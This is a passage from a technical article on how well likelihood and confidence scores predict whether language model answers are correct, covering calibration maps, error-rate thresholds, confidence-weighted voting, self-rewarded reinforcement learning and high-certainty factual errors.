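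The maps also removed most of the difference in ECE between answer-token and full-output scores. For Llama on GSMHard, isotonic regression brought the ECE of the arithmetic mean to 0.064 over the answer tokens and 0.055 over the full output. With enough graded answers to fit a map, a low raw ECE is therefore a weak reason to prefer one score over another, and AUROC is the better guide. A map can also worsen an ECE that is already low, as it did for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, where the ECE of the geometric mean over the full output rose from 0.025 to 0.035.

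Despite these large reductions in ECE, the scores were little better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Giving every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy yields a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.145 for Llama on GSM8K. The isotonic map's Brier score was only slightly better, at 0.134. For Qwen on GSMHard, the map was slightly worse than the constant score, at 0.217 against 0.210. Most of the gain in calibration came from lowering the average score to match accuracy.

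### Why harder questions can need fewer labels

For Llama's answer-token score, about 50 graded examples were enough for a substantial improvement on all three datasets. GSMHard, the hardest, needed fewer than the other two. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of errors in a random sample from a harder dataset. At the test accuracies, 50 answers would include about 33 errors on GSMHard but only about 9 on GSM8K or SVAMP. Fitting a map from score to probability requires estimating how often high-scoring answers are wrong, and a sample with few errors gives little evidence of that.

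The size of the initial error probably matters too. An accuracy estimated from 50 answers is typically off by five to seven percentage points. That is small compared with a raw ECE of 0.622 but a large fraction of an ECE of 0.166.

A very accurate model can make no errors in a small sample. Qwen3-8B-Thinking reached 97.2% accuracy on SVAMP, so about 24% of random samples of 50 questions would contain no errors. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the best-fitting temperature for such a sample is zero, which pushes the probability of the model's chosen option to 1 and makes an overconfident model more overconfident. They suggest not allowing temperatures below 1, or adding a mild penalty against extreme values.

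Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the sample when labels are scarce. A map from scores to probabilities fitted on that sample will underestimate how often answers are correct, so it needs correcting. Weighting each answer by how common its kind is in normal use fixes this.

### Using a map on other data

A map fitted on one dataset can improve or worsen calibration on another. The next table shows the ECE of the same answer-token score when Ma and colleagues applied a map to data they had not fitted it on. "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

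| Map fitted on | Used on | Raw | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

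For Llama, applying the isotonic map from GSM8K to GSMHard lowered ECE by 0.209, but the map didn't lower the scores nearly enough, and ECE was still very high at 0.413. Applying the map from GSMHard to GSM8K raised ECE by 0.189, because it lowered the scores too far for problems that Llama usually got right.

The isotonic maps fitted on Qwen and applied to Llama failed badly on GSM8K and worked well on GSMHard, probably for the same reason. Qwen's answer-token scores are almost all close to 1, so Llama's slightly lower scores look like those of Qwen's least reliable answers. The maps therefore give Llama low probabilities on both datasets, which suits GSMHard because Llama is usually wrong there.

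Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested transfer more widely in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Eight small models judged another model's answers and stated the probability that each was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted maps to these probabilities on one kind of task and applied them to another, using eight kinds of task in 448 combinations. A Platt map from another task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, and a temperature from another task did so in 13%. Fitting the temperature on just 16 graded answers from the new task lowered that 13% to 9%. Each case had only 24 test answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

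Ungraded answers from the new task can't replace those labels without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this by imagining two tasks with identical questions and scores, but with 25% of answers right in one and 75% in the other. Ungraded data look the same in both, so any map gives the same probability, which must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

### Choosing a threshold: an invented example

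In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. A threshold on its likelihood score accepts 765 of the right answers (85%) and 30 of the wrong ones (30%), so 3.8% of the 795 accepted answers are wrong. Someone checks the other 205 answers by hand, and 70 of them (34%) are wrong. The 30 accepted errors are the confidently wrong answers at this threshold.

Two tighter cut-offs accept fewer answers of both kinds:

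| Cut-off | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Error rate among accepted | Flagged | Share of flagged that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | – |
| First | 765 | 30 | 3.8% | 205 | 34% |
| Tighter | 630 | 15 | 2.3% | 355 | 24% |
| Tightest | 450 | 7 | 1.5% | 543 | 17% |

The first cut-off requires about three checks for each error it catches. The next, tighter cut-off adds 150 checks and catches 15 more errors, or ten checks per additional error. The last adds 188 checks and catches 8 more errors, or about 24 checks per additional error, and still misses seven. If catching an error is worth 20 checks, only the first tightening is worthwhile.

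A well-calibrated probability lets a user make the same decision about a single answer. At that cost, checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, so the cut-off is a 0.95 probability of being correct. The error rate among all accepted answers should then be below 5%, because answers at the cut-off have a 5% chance of being wrong and answers above it have a lower chance.

The error rate among accepted answers also depends on what share of all answers are wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the first cut-off still accepted 85% of right and 30% of wrong answers, it would accept 510 right and 120 wrong ones. The error rate would rise from 3.8% to 19%, even though the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

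Changing the map without changing the cut-off can also make results worse. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each withheld answer. Adding a Platt map fitted on other tasks reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Reporting a threshold so that others can check it

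A low error rate among high-scoring answers often rests on very few errors, so it needs a confidence limit. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the error rate at which a sample with so few errors would have a probability of only δ. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use it to choose cut-offs. With w errors among m accepted answers, it is:

upper limit = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)

Standard statistics software provides BetaInv, the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. With δ = 0.05, the limits for the three invented cut-offs are 5.1%, 3.6% and 2.9%, compared with observed rates of 3.8%, 2.3% and 1.5%. Two errors in 100 accepted answers give a limit of 6.2%, and no errors in 100 still give 3.0%. A bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the test answers, fails in that last case because every resample would also contain no errors.

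*COIN* computes this limit for each possible cut-off and picks the one that accepts the most answers while keeping the limit below a target. Trying many cut-offs on the same answers makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. Shen corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of cut-offs tried. With 20 cut-offs, the limit for 100 answers with no errors rises from 3.0% to 5.8%. The alternative is to choose the cut-off on one set of graded answers and measure its error rate on another.

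Certifying a low error rate requires many graded answers. Shen used 200 graded questions for each of 22 pairings of model and task, and could certify an error rate of at most 20% for only three pairings and at most 10% for none. The guarantee also holds only for new answers drawn independently from the same source as the graded ones. When Shen applied the cut-offs from the science questions to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

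A report that lets others check the first invented cut-off would include the following results. The cut-off accepted 795 of 1,000 held-out answers, of which 30 were wrong (3.8%, with a 95% upper limit of 5.1%). It flagged the other 205, of which 70 were wrong. It therefore missed 30 of the 100 errors (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 40%). To repeat the test, others would also need the exact model, the prompt, the tokens scored, the combining rule, the map with its fitted values, the grading method and the way the cut-off was chosen. Publishing each answer's grade and score would let anyone recompute the results at a different threshold, but the scores need to be unrounded because rounding could turn distinct saturated scores into ties.

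## Comparing different questions and comparing answers to one question

A threshold sorts answers to many different questions. Some systems use likelihood for a different task: they sample several answers to one question and return the highest-scoring one, or give high-scoring answers more weight in a vote. A score that does well at the first task can fail at the second. In this invented example, a model solves two problems three times each, and the score is the length-normalised likelihood of the full output:

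| Question | Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 0.93 | Yes |
| | 102 | 0.91 | Yes |
| | 112 | 0.95 | No |
| How many primes are below 200? | 46 | 0.62 | Yes |
| | 45 | 0.66 | No |
| | 48 | 0.64 | No |

A threshold of 0.80 accepts three answers, two of them right, and rejects three, one of them right. Accuracy rises from 50% for all six answers to 67% for the accepted ones. But the highest-scoring answer to each question is wrong.

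### How a pooled AUROC hides the problem

Researchers usually compute AUROC over the answers to all questions together, which mixes the two comparisons. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although it is 0.5 within each question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar example and gives the name "within-question discrimination" to the ability to tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

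Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities in five open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Within each question, they computed the ordinary AUROC, then averaged it over all questions with both right and wrong answers. Across questions, they took pairs of questions that the model answers correctly at different rates and measured how often the easier one had the higher mean score. The table shows results for the logit gap, which is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the output. For both measures, 0.5 is chance.

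| Model | Within a question | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The logit gap was one of the two best scores tested. The average log-probability of the most likely token, which is closer to a plain likelihood score, reached only 0.528 when comparing answers to the same question and 0.659 when comparing different questions.

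About 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC of the logit gap was 0.799 even though it was only 0.583 for pairs from the same question. A high pooled AUROC is therefore almost no evidence that a score can be used to choose between answers to one question. Testing each right answer against a single wrong one doesn't solve this, because it can inflate the results.

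Part of the advantage across questions comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. When Zhou and colleagues excluded these, the average for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, which was no longer clearly above the 0.615 found within a question. The full advantage still helps someone who wants to flag unreliable answers, because real use includes questions the model never gets right.

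The two kinds of information also come from different parts of the output. The first 1,000 tokens were about as useful as longer stretches for ranking questions by difficulty, but short openings were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The end of the output was better for separating those answers, although the answer tokens alone still gave a weak average AUROC of 0.633 within a question.

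### Likelihood and accuracy at four levels

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied the log-probability of whole outputs from 14 base and post-trained models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, all with at most 8 billion parameters. They limited outputs to 3,072 tokens and ran Qwen3 without its long reasoning mode in the main tests, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

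The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (code), MedQA (medical questions) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Each contributed 445 to 500 prompts. Zenn and Geiping produced the outputs with eight decoding methods, which are procedures for turning token probabilities into text:

| Method | How it produces an output |
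|---|---|
| Low-temperature sampling | Favours likely tokens at each step |
| Top-k sampling | Samples from the k most likely tokens |
| Top-p sampling | Samples from the smallest set of top tokens with a total probability above p |
| ε-sampling | Samples from tokens with a probability above ε |
| Beam search | Extends several partial outputs and keeps the most likely |
| Best-of-N | Samples N full outputs and returns the most likely |
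| Scalable power sampling | Adds blocks of tokens, looking ahead to estimate how likely the continuations are |
| Power-SMC | Grows many outputs in parallel and resamples them by weight |

The last two approximate a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

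Zenn and Geiping then compared likelihood with correctness at four levels:

| Level | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question | Mostly a positive correlation |
| Within a question | The sampled answer | Correlations centred on zero |
| Within a method | The method's setting | Likelihood almost always rises, accuracy rises or falls |
| Across methods | The decoding method | No consistent relationship |

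For the first level, Zenn and Geiping sorted answers by log-probability into ten equal bins and correlated each bin's average log-probability with its accuracy. The correlation depended mainly on the dataset and the model, and much less on the decoding method. It was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On IFEval, it was negative for base models, often strongly, and small but positive for post-trained ones. They suggest that the base models may have seen few examples of instruction following in training.

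A correlation between bin averages looks stronger than the relationship between single answers. If accuracy rose evenly from 50% in the lowest bin to 59% in the highest, the correlation could be perfect while the AUROC was only about 0.53. Output length could also affect the results, but using the average log-probability per token hardly changed the rank correlations within datasets.

The within-dataset correlation tended to be higher where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of dataset, method and model, its correlation with accuracy was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. This may be because, when a model is usually wrong, its most likely answers are often its most common mistakes. Likelihood is then least useful on the tasks where the model makes the most errors.

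Post-trained models had positive correlations more consistently than base models. This surprised Zenn and Geiping because base models are usually better calibrated, but good calibration doesn't imply good ranking.

The comparison of answers to the same question used 32 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The rank correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. They tended to be higher on questions the model answered correctly more often, but they varied widely. The low temperature may have weakened the correlations by making the 32 answers more alike. Splitting probability among different wordings of an answer can also change the score without affecting correctness.

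Changing a decoding method's settings to get more likely outputs raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. No method consistently beat low-temperature sampling across datasets, even when Zenn and Geiping used the test results to pick each method's best setting.

A formula from the paper helps explain why. Under the power distribution, accuracy on a question changes with α as follows:

d(accuracy) / dα = Cov(correctness, log P)

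The covariance is over answers to that one question, so favouring likely outputs more strongly helps only if its right answers tend to be the more likely ones. If this is true of some questions and false of others, the gains and losses largely cancel out.

### Picking the most likely of N samples

Picking one of several answers to a question by likelihood relies entirely on the within-question comparison. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They also proposed an alternative score, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

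self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the output, V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of candidate j at position i. The token confidence in *Deep Think with Confidence* is a similar measure that uses only the most probable candidates.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with 32 samples per question on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the other benchmarks. CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a short program.

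| How the answer is chosen | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.3 | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 26.7 | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |

Selecting an answer by either score was more accurate than taking the first usable one, so both scores carry some information about which answer is right. But a majority vote, which ignores confidence, was more accurate than either on all four benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, selection by perplexity got worse with more samples. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 53.3% with 8 samples to 52.0% with 64, probably because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a wrong answer with an unusually high likelihood.

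Selection by confidence is more useful when no two outputs are the same, so voting is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty out of 64 raised the Llama model's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9% and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 52.1% to 55.4%.

### Weighting and filtering votes

A weighted vote adds up the scores of all samples that give the same answer. In the opening example, 102 wins with 0.93 + 0.91 = 1.84 against 0.95 for 112, even though 112 has the highest single score. But a right answer that few samples give can lose the vote even if it scores highest. Zhou and colleagues describe a question on which four samples give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only right sample scores 2, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. The accuracy of a vote is therefore a poor measure of how good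 the score is.

The weighted vote in the table above uses ranks instead of raw scores. A sample with rank r out of N gets (N − r + 1)^p votes, where p controls how much confidence counts, and p = 0 gives a plain majority vote. With p = 1.2, the weighted vote gained 0.4 to 0.7 points over the majority vote on three benchmarks and nothing on GSM8K. Taking the answer with the highest average self-certainty did far worse, with 32.9% accuracy on MATH compared with 63.4% for the majority vote. An average does not depend on how many samples agree, so a rare answer with one high score can beat a common answer.

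Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by plain likelihood often did worse than an unweighted majority vote when answers were sampled at low temperature. This is what we would expect if, for most questions, an answer's likelihood is unrelated to whether it is correct.

The strongest results for confidence come from filtering. *Deep Think with Confidence* samples 512 solutions to each problem, keeps the 10% with the highest confidence and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics competitions when the score is the average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens:

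| Model | Competition | Majority vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The gains for DeepSeek-8B are large, but they don't extend to every model. The paper attributes the losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so even the 14-point gain amounts to about four problems. The paper averages over 64 repeated draws, which reduces the noise from sampling solutions but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

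A version that stops low-confidence solutions early used 43–85% fewer tokens than the full vote, with similar or better accuracy in most cases. But on a much smaller model, Mallappa found no consistent gain from filtering before a vote, and early stopping was no better than sampling fewer solutions. MATH500 left almost no room for improvement in that test, because the majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one of the 16 solutions was right on 92.5%.

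Confidence may be more useful for deciding how many solutions to sample for a question. For each question, Zhou and colleagues sampled solutions until 32 had a confident first 1,000 tokens, up to a limit of 256 solutions. They then weighted each solution's vote by the confidence rank of its last 500 tokens. Accuracy averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 solutions, and the method used 17.6% as many tokens. It saved tokens by comparing questions, while the accuracy gain, which appeared in four of the five models, came from comparing answers to the same question.

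### Training a model on its own confidence

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards a model for answers that match a known solution. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) replaces this reward with self-certainty. Its method, Intuitor, samples several answers to each question and trains the model to produce those with higher self-certainty more often. This requires no known solutions, but it depends on comparing answers to the same question, where confidence is the least reliable sign of correctness. Using likelihood as the reward in the opening example would reinforce the answers 112 and 45.

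Other versions reward low entropy, the product of the token probabilities or their average logarithm, which is the logarithm of the length-normalised likelihood. A related method rewards agreement with the majority answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all of these sharpen the model's existing preferences. For the majority reward, let m be the probability of the majority answer. Training to the optimum for a fixed reward would change it to:

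m′ = m × e^(1/β) / (m × e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

The constant β sets how strongly a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three such rounds. Actual training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority answer. Early on, this matched or beat training with the correct answers on three competition benchmarks. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Entropy also fell faster than in training with correct answers, so high token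 confidence became easier to reach. A confidence threshold fitted before such training could therefore let through many more errors afterwards.

The form of the decline depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of token probabilities led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. He and colleagues suggest averaging would reduce this problem, but in their own tests, rewarding the average log-probability led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The decline was slowest with self-certainty and the majority reward.

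He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the initial preference, right or wrong. It changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on six other problems, most of which had a wrong highest-reward answer, still corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. These were favourable cases, because training on each of them individually had also corrected the answer. Still, they show how accuracy can improve even when training reinforces errors on the training problems.

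*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested more directly whether wrong rewards cause the collapse. Training on majority answers improved the model at first and then quickly made it worse. The share of majority answers that were correct was already falling before performance dropped sharply. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from the training signal, performance stayed stable. This suggests that the wrong answers were the main cause, but removing them requires knowing the correct answers, which the method was meant to do without.

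*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to changes that affect all answers in the same way, such as a preference for one value or format. Such a change is rewarded on every problem at once, so it can grow faster than changes specific to one problem. The paper found that collapse became worse with larger training sets, which fits He and colleagues' finding that training on small sets can avoid collapse, even if the model's initial answers are all wrong.

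Researchers are also trying to make the gains last. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses self-certainty selectively and reports better performance than earlier methods of this kind. Zenn and Geiping tried a simpler approach, fine-tuning models on outputs from decoding methods that favour high likelihood. This often helped on MATH500, the one dataset where likelihood and correctness were, on average, positively correlated among answers to the same question. Results on the other datasets were mixed.

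## Factual errors the model finds likely

An answer gets a high likelihood score when the training text makes it predictable, and some false answers are very predictable. Suppose nine in ten passages on a question repeat a popular error and one gives the correct answer. To minimize average code length, a model would give the error a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer 0.1, so the error would take 0.15 bits to encode and the correct answer 3.3 bits.

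Common misconceptions are the clearest example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify them as "garbage in, garbage out", since a base model can repeat the mistakes in its training text. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors. Enough remain to make a threshold fail, as Shen's cut-offs for stated confidence did on TruthfulQA.

A false answer can also be predictable when no passage states it, because it follows a frequent association. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a prompt that describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because text about relativity often mentions him. Under their theory, the odds of the wrong answer over the right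 one are at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations occur in training. The theory assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, so it describes when such errors would occur, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

Hu and colleagues tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own, so it had the information but did not use it. The error rates don't show how much probability the models assigned to the wrong answers. The best evidence on that comes from two studies by Simhi and colleagues.

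### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues found the false answer about hydrochloric acid while looking for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the search. Both studies used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the Google questions.

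Given three worked examples, the model first answers each question six times, once by always picking the most likely token and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the reference exactly, the researchers conclude that the model has the knowledge. They then ask the question again with a different introduction and only one worked example. If the new answer is wrong, they check whether the model's certainty in it is above a threshold.

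In the follow-up, the base models gave six correct answers to about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and none to about 30%. On the Google questions, the figures were 31–35% and 60–64%. Few questions got one to five correct answers.

The first study used two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, face a hard test they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The follow-up added personas, instructions to be truthful and a "realistic" group of ordinary requests, which annotators rated as neutral. With these introductions, models gave wrong answers to 4–14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. Asking for accuracy didn't prevent this. When told to be truthful and accurate, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national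 animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the margin between that token and the runner-up, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning. The table shows the percentage of these errors that counted as highly certain for Mistral with the realistic introductions:

| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Google questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Google questions |
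|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Margin | 18.1 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

The range across all models and measures was 9% to 43%, compared with 10% to 40% for the two introductions in the first study. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With realistic introductions, the base version of Mistral wrongly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer. Of those errors, 17.6% were highly certain by first-token probability, which is a little under 1% of the questions it could answer. The same calculation gives nearly 4% on the Google questions.

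Highly certain errors also tend to recur when the introduction changes. In the first study, the instruction-tuned Mistral's most certain errors on TriviaQA overlapped by 36% between the two introductions, compared with 14% for its least certain errors and 8% for random selections of its errors. Certainty made little difference in the base version, where the overlap was 28% for the most certain errors and 23% for the least certain.

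### What "has the knowledge" means

Six correct answers show that the model reliably produces the right string after one kind of prompt, but not that it puts nearly all its probability on that string. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8 and one wrong answer has the other 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.94, so five samples will all be right 74% of the time. A question can therefore pass the test even if the model gives a fifth of its probability to a wrong answer.

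Six failures also don't prove that the model lacks the fact. Simhi and colleagues cite evidence that a model can encode a fact in its internal state and still consistently fail to produce it.

They checked their division with steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. The change was the average difference between activations on right answers and on wrong ones. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly six times, but only 5–7% of those on questions it had never got right. The two groups differ, but steering left most errors in the first group uncorrected, so it can't confirm that the model had the knowledge in any particular case.

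Some answers counted as high-certainty errors may not be wrong. The first study prints six examples, and two are defensible. Asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", the usual term in ecology, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. The other four answers are wrong, and two of them follow strong associations. One model said the singer Miley Cyrus wrote "The Climb", and another said J.K. Rowling was the publisher of a Harry Potter book.

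In their first study, Simhi and colleagues discarded 10–45% of the apparent errors with rules meant to remove misgraded answers. In the follow-up, they read 40 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially correct. But misgraded answers probably make up a larger share of the certain errors, because correct answers tend to score high. Suppose one in 40 apparent errors is actually correct, and 20% of apparent errors score above the threshold. If all the misgraded answers are in that 20%, one in eight "certain errors" is a correct answer.

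### How much depends on the threshold

Both studies set the threshold at the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. Halving every probability would therefore halve the threshold but leave the 9–43% range unchanged. The range measures how much the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, not how high wrong answers score. The six printed examples have first-token probabilities from 0.31 to 0.99. Withholding every answer below 0.90 would exclude four of them, including the one about species richness, but would still miss about a fifth of the instruction-tuned Mistral's errors.

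The follow-up also tested existing filters on only the errors the model made with high certainty. Filters based on certainty caught far fewer of these than of errors in general, which was inevitable because Simhi and colleagues had selected the errors for high certainty. Performance fell much less for classifiers that use the model's internal activations. Training such a classifier on more examples of these high-certainty errors improved the result by 1 to 5 percentage points.

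### Training on right and wrong solutions

These studies use models that were already trained, on data too large and varied to trace why a particular falsehood became likely. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) controlled the data by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

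In one version, the errors were random. In the other, the wrong solutions used the same false rule for every problem of a given type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Both versions had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Earlier work usually tested a model's preference by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this comparison favours the truth whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 equally among ten wrong ones. The correct answer beats any one of them by 0.5 to 0.05, although the model gives truth and error the same total. His correction is to add up every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

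share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table gives the results in percent. The pairwise accuracy column shows how often the model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the correct solution than to the one wrong solution in the training data.

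| Parameters | Random errors, share against all | Random errors, share against one | Random errors, pairwise accuracy | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, 9.0 points above an even split. Against a single error, the margin above an even split was 27.6 points measured by probability share and 37.4 points measured by accuracy, or about three and four times as large.

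The correct solution's share was only 48.8% against one false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability, but the correct solution's share was still only 49.3% among solutions of equal length. The model thus gave the truth no measurable advantage in probability over a consistent falsehood that was equally common.

The low shares at small sizes don't mean that small models prefer errors. Krestnikov also trained models on only correct solutions to a related set of problems, and the smallest still gave about a third of the measured probability to wrong solutions. The 86-million-parameter model gave them 0.3%. On a second set of problems, made by a different generator, the share was 59.4% at the largest size, and the effect appeared from 12 million parameters up.

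Splitting probability among many random errors makes the pairwise test unreliable, but it also makes each error easier to detect. The random errors had an average of 12 possible forms. If these shared the remaining 41% equally, each would have a probability of 0.034 and take 4.9 bits to encode, compared with 0.8 bits for the correct solution, so a likelihood threshold would easily separate them. When the errors all follow one false rule, the wrong solution takes 0.97 bits and the correct one 1.04, so no threshold could reject the wrong solution and keep the correct one. An error's likelihood may therefore depend more on whether the errors in the training data are consistent with each other than on how much probability the model assigns to the correct solution.

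Frequency can outweigh any preference for the correct solution. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because the false rule allows only one wrong solution. The experiment is a small, controlled version of a common misconception. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and train on much more varied text.

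### Is compression the reason?

The title of Krestnikov's paper suggests an explanation. A model that compresses its training data can store one correct rule in little space, whereas it has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule takes up no more space than the true one, so compression would not favour either. If this is right, the model should assign less probability to false systems that take more information to describe.

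Krestnikov tested that prediction twice and withdrew it. In the first test, he chose the false rule for each problem at random from a list. Going from one false rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, entirely because the incorrect solutions' share was split between two rules. The correct solution's share of the total stayed at 48%.

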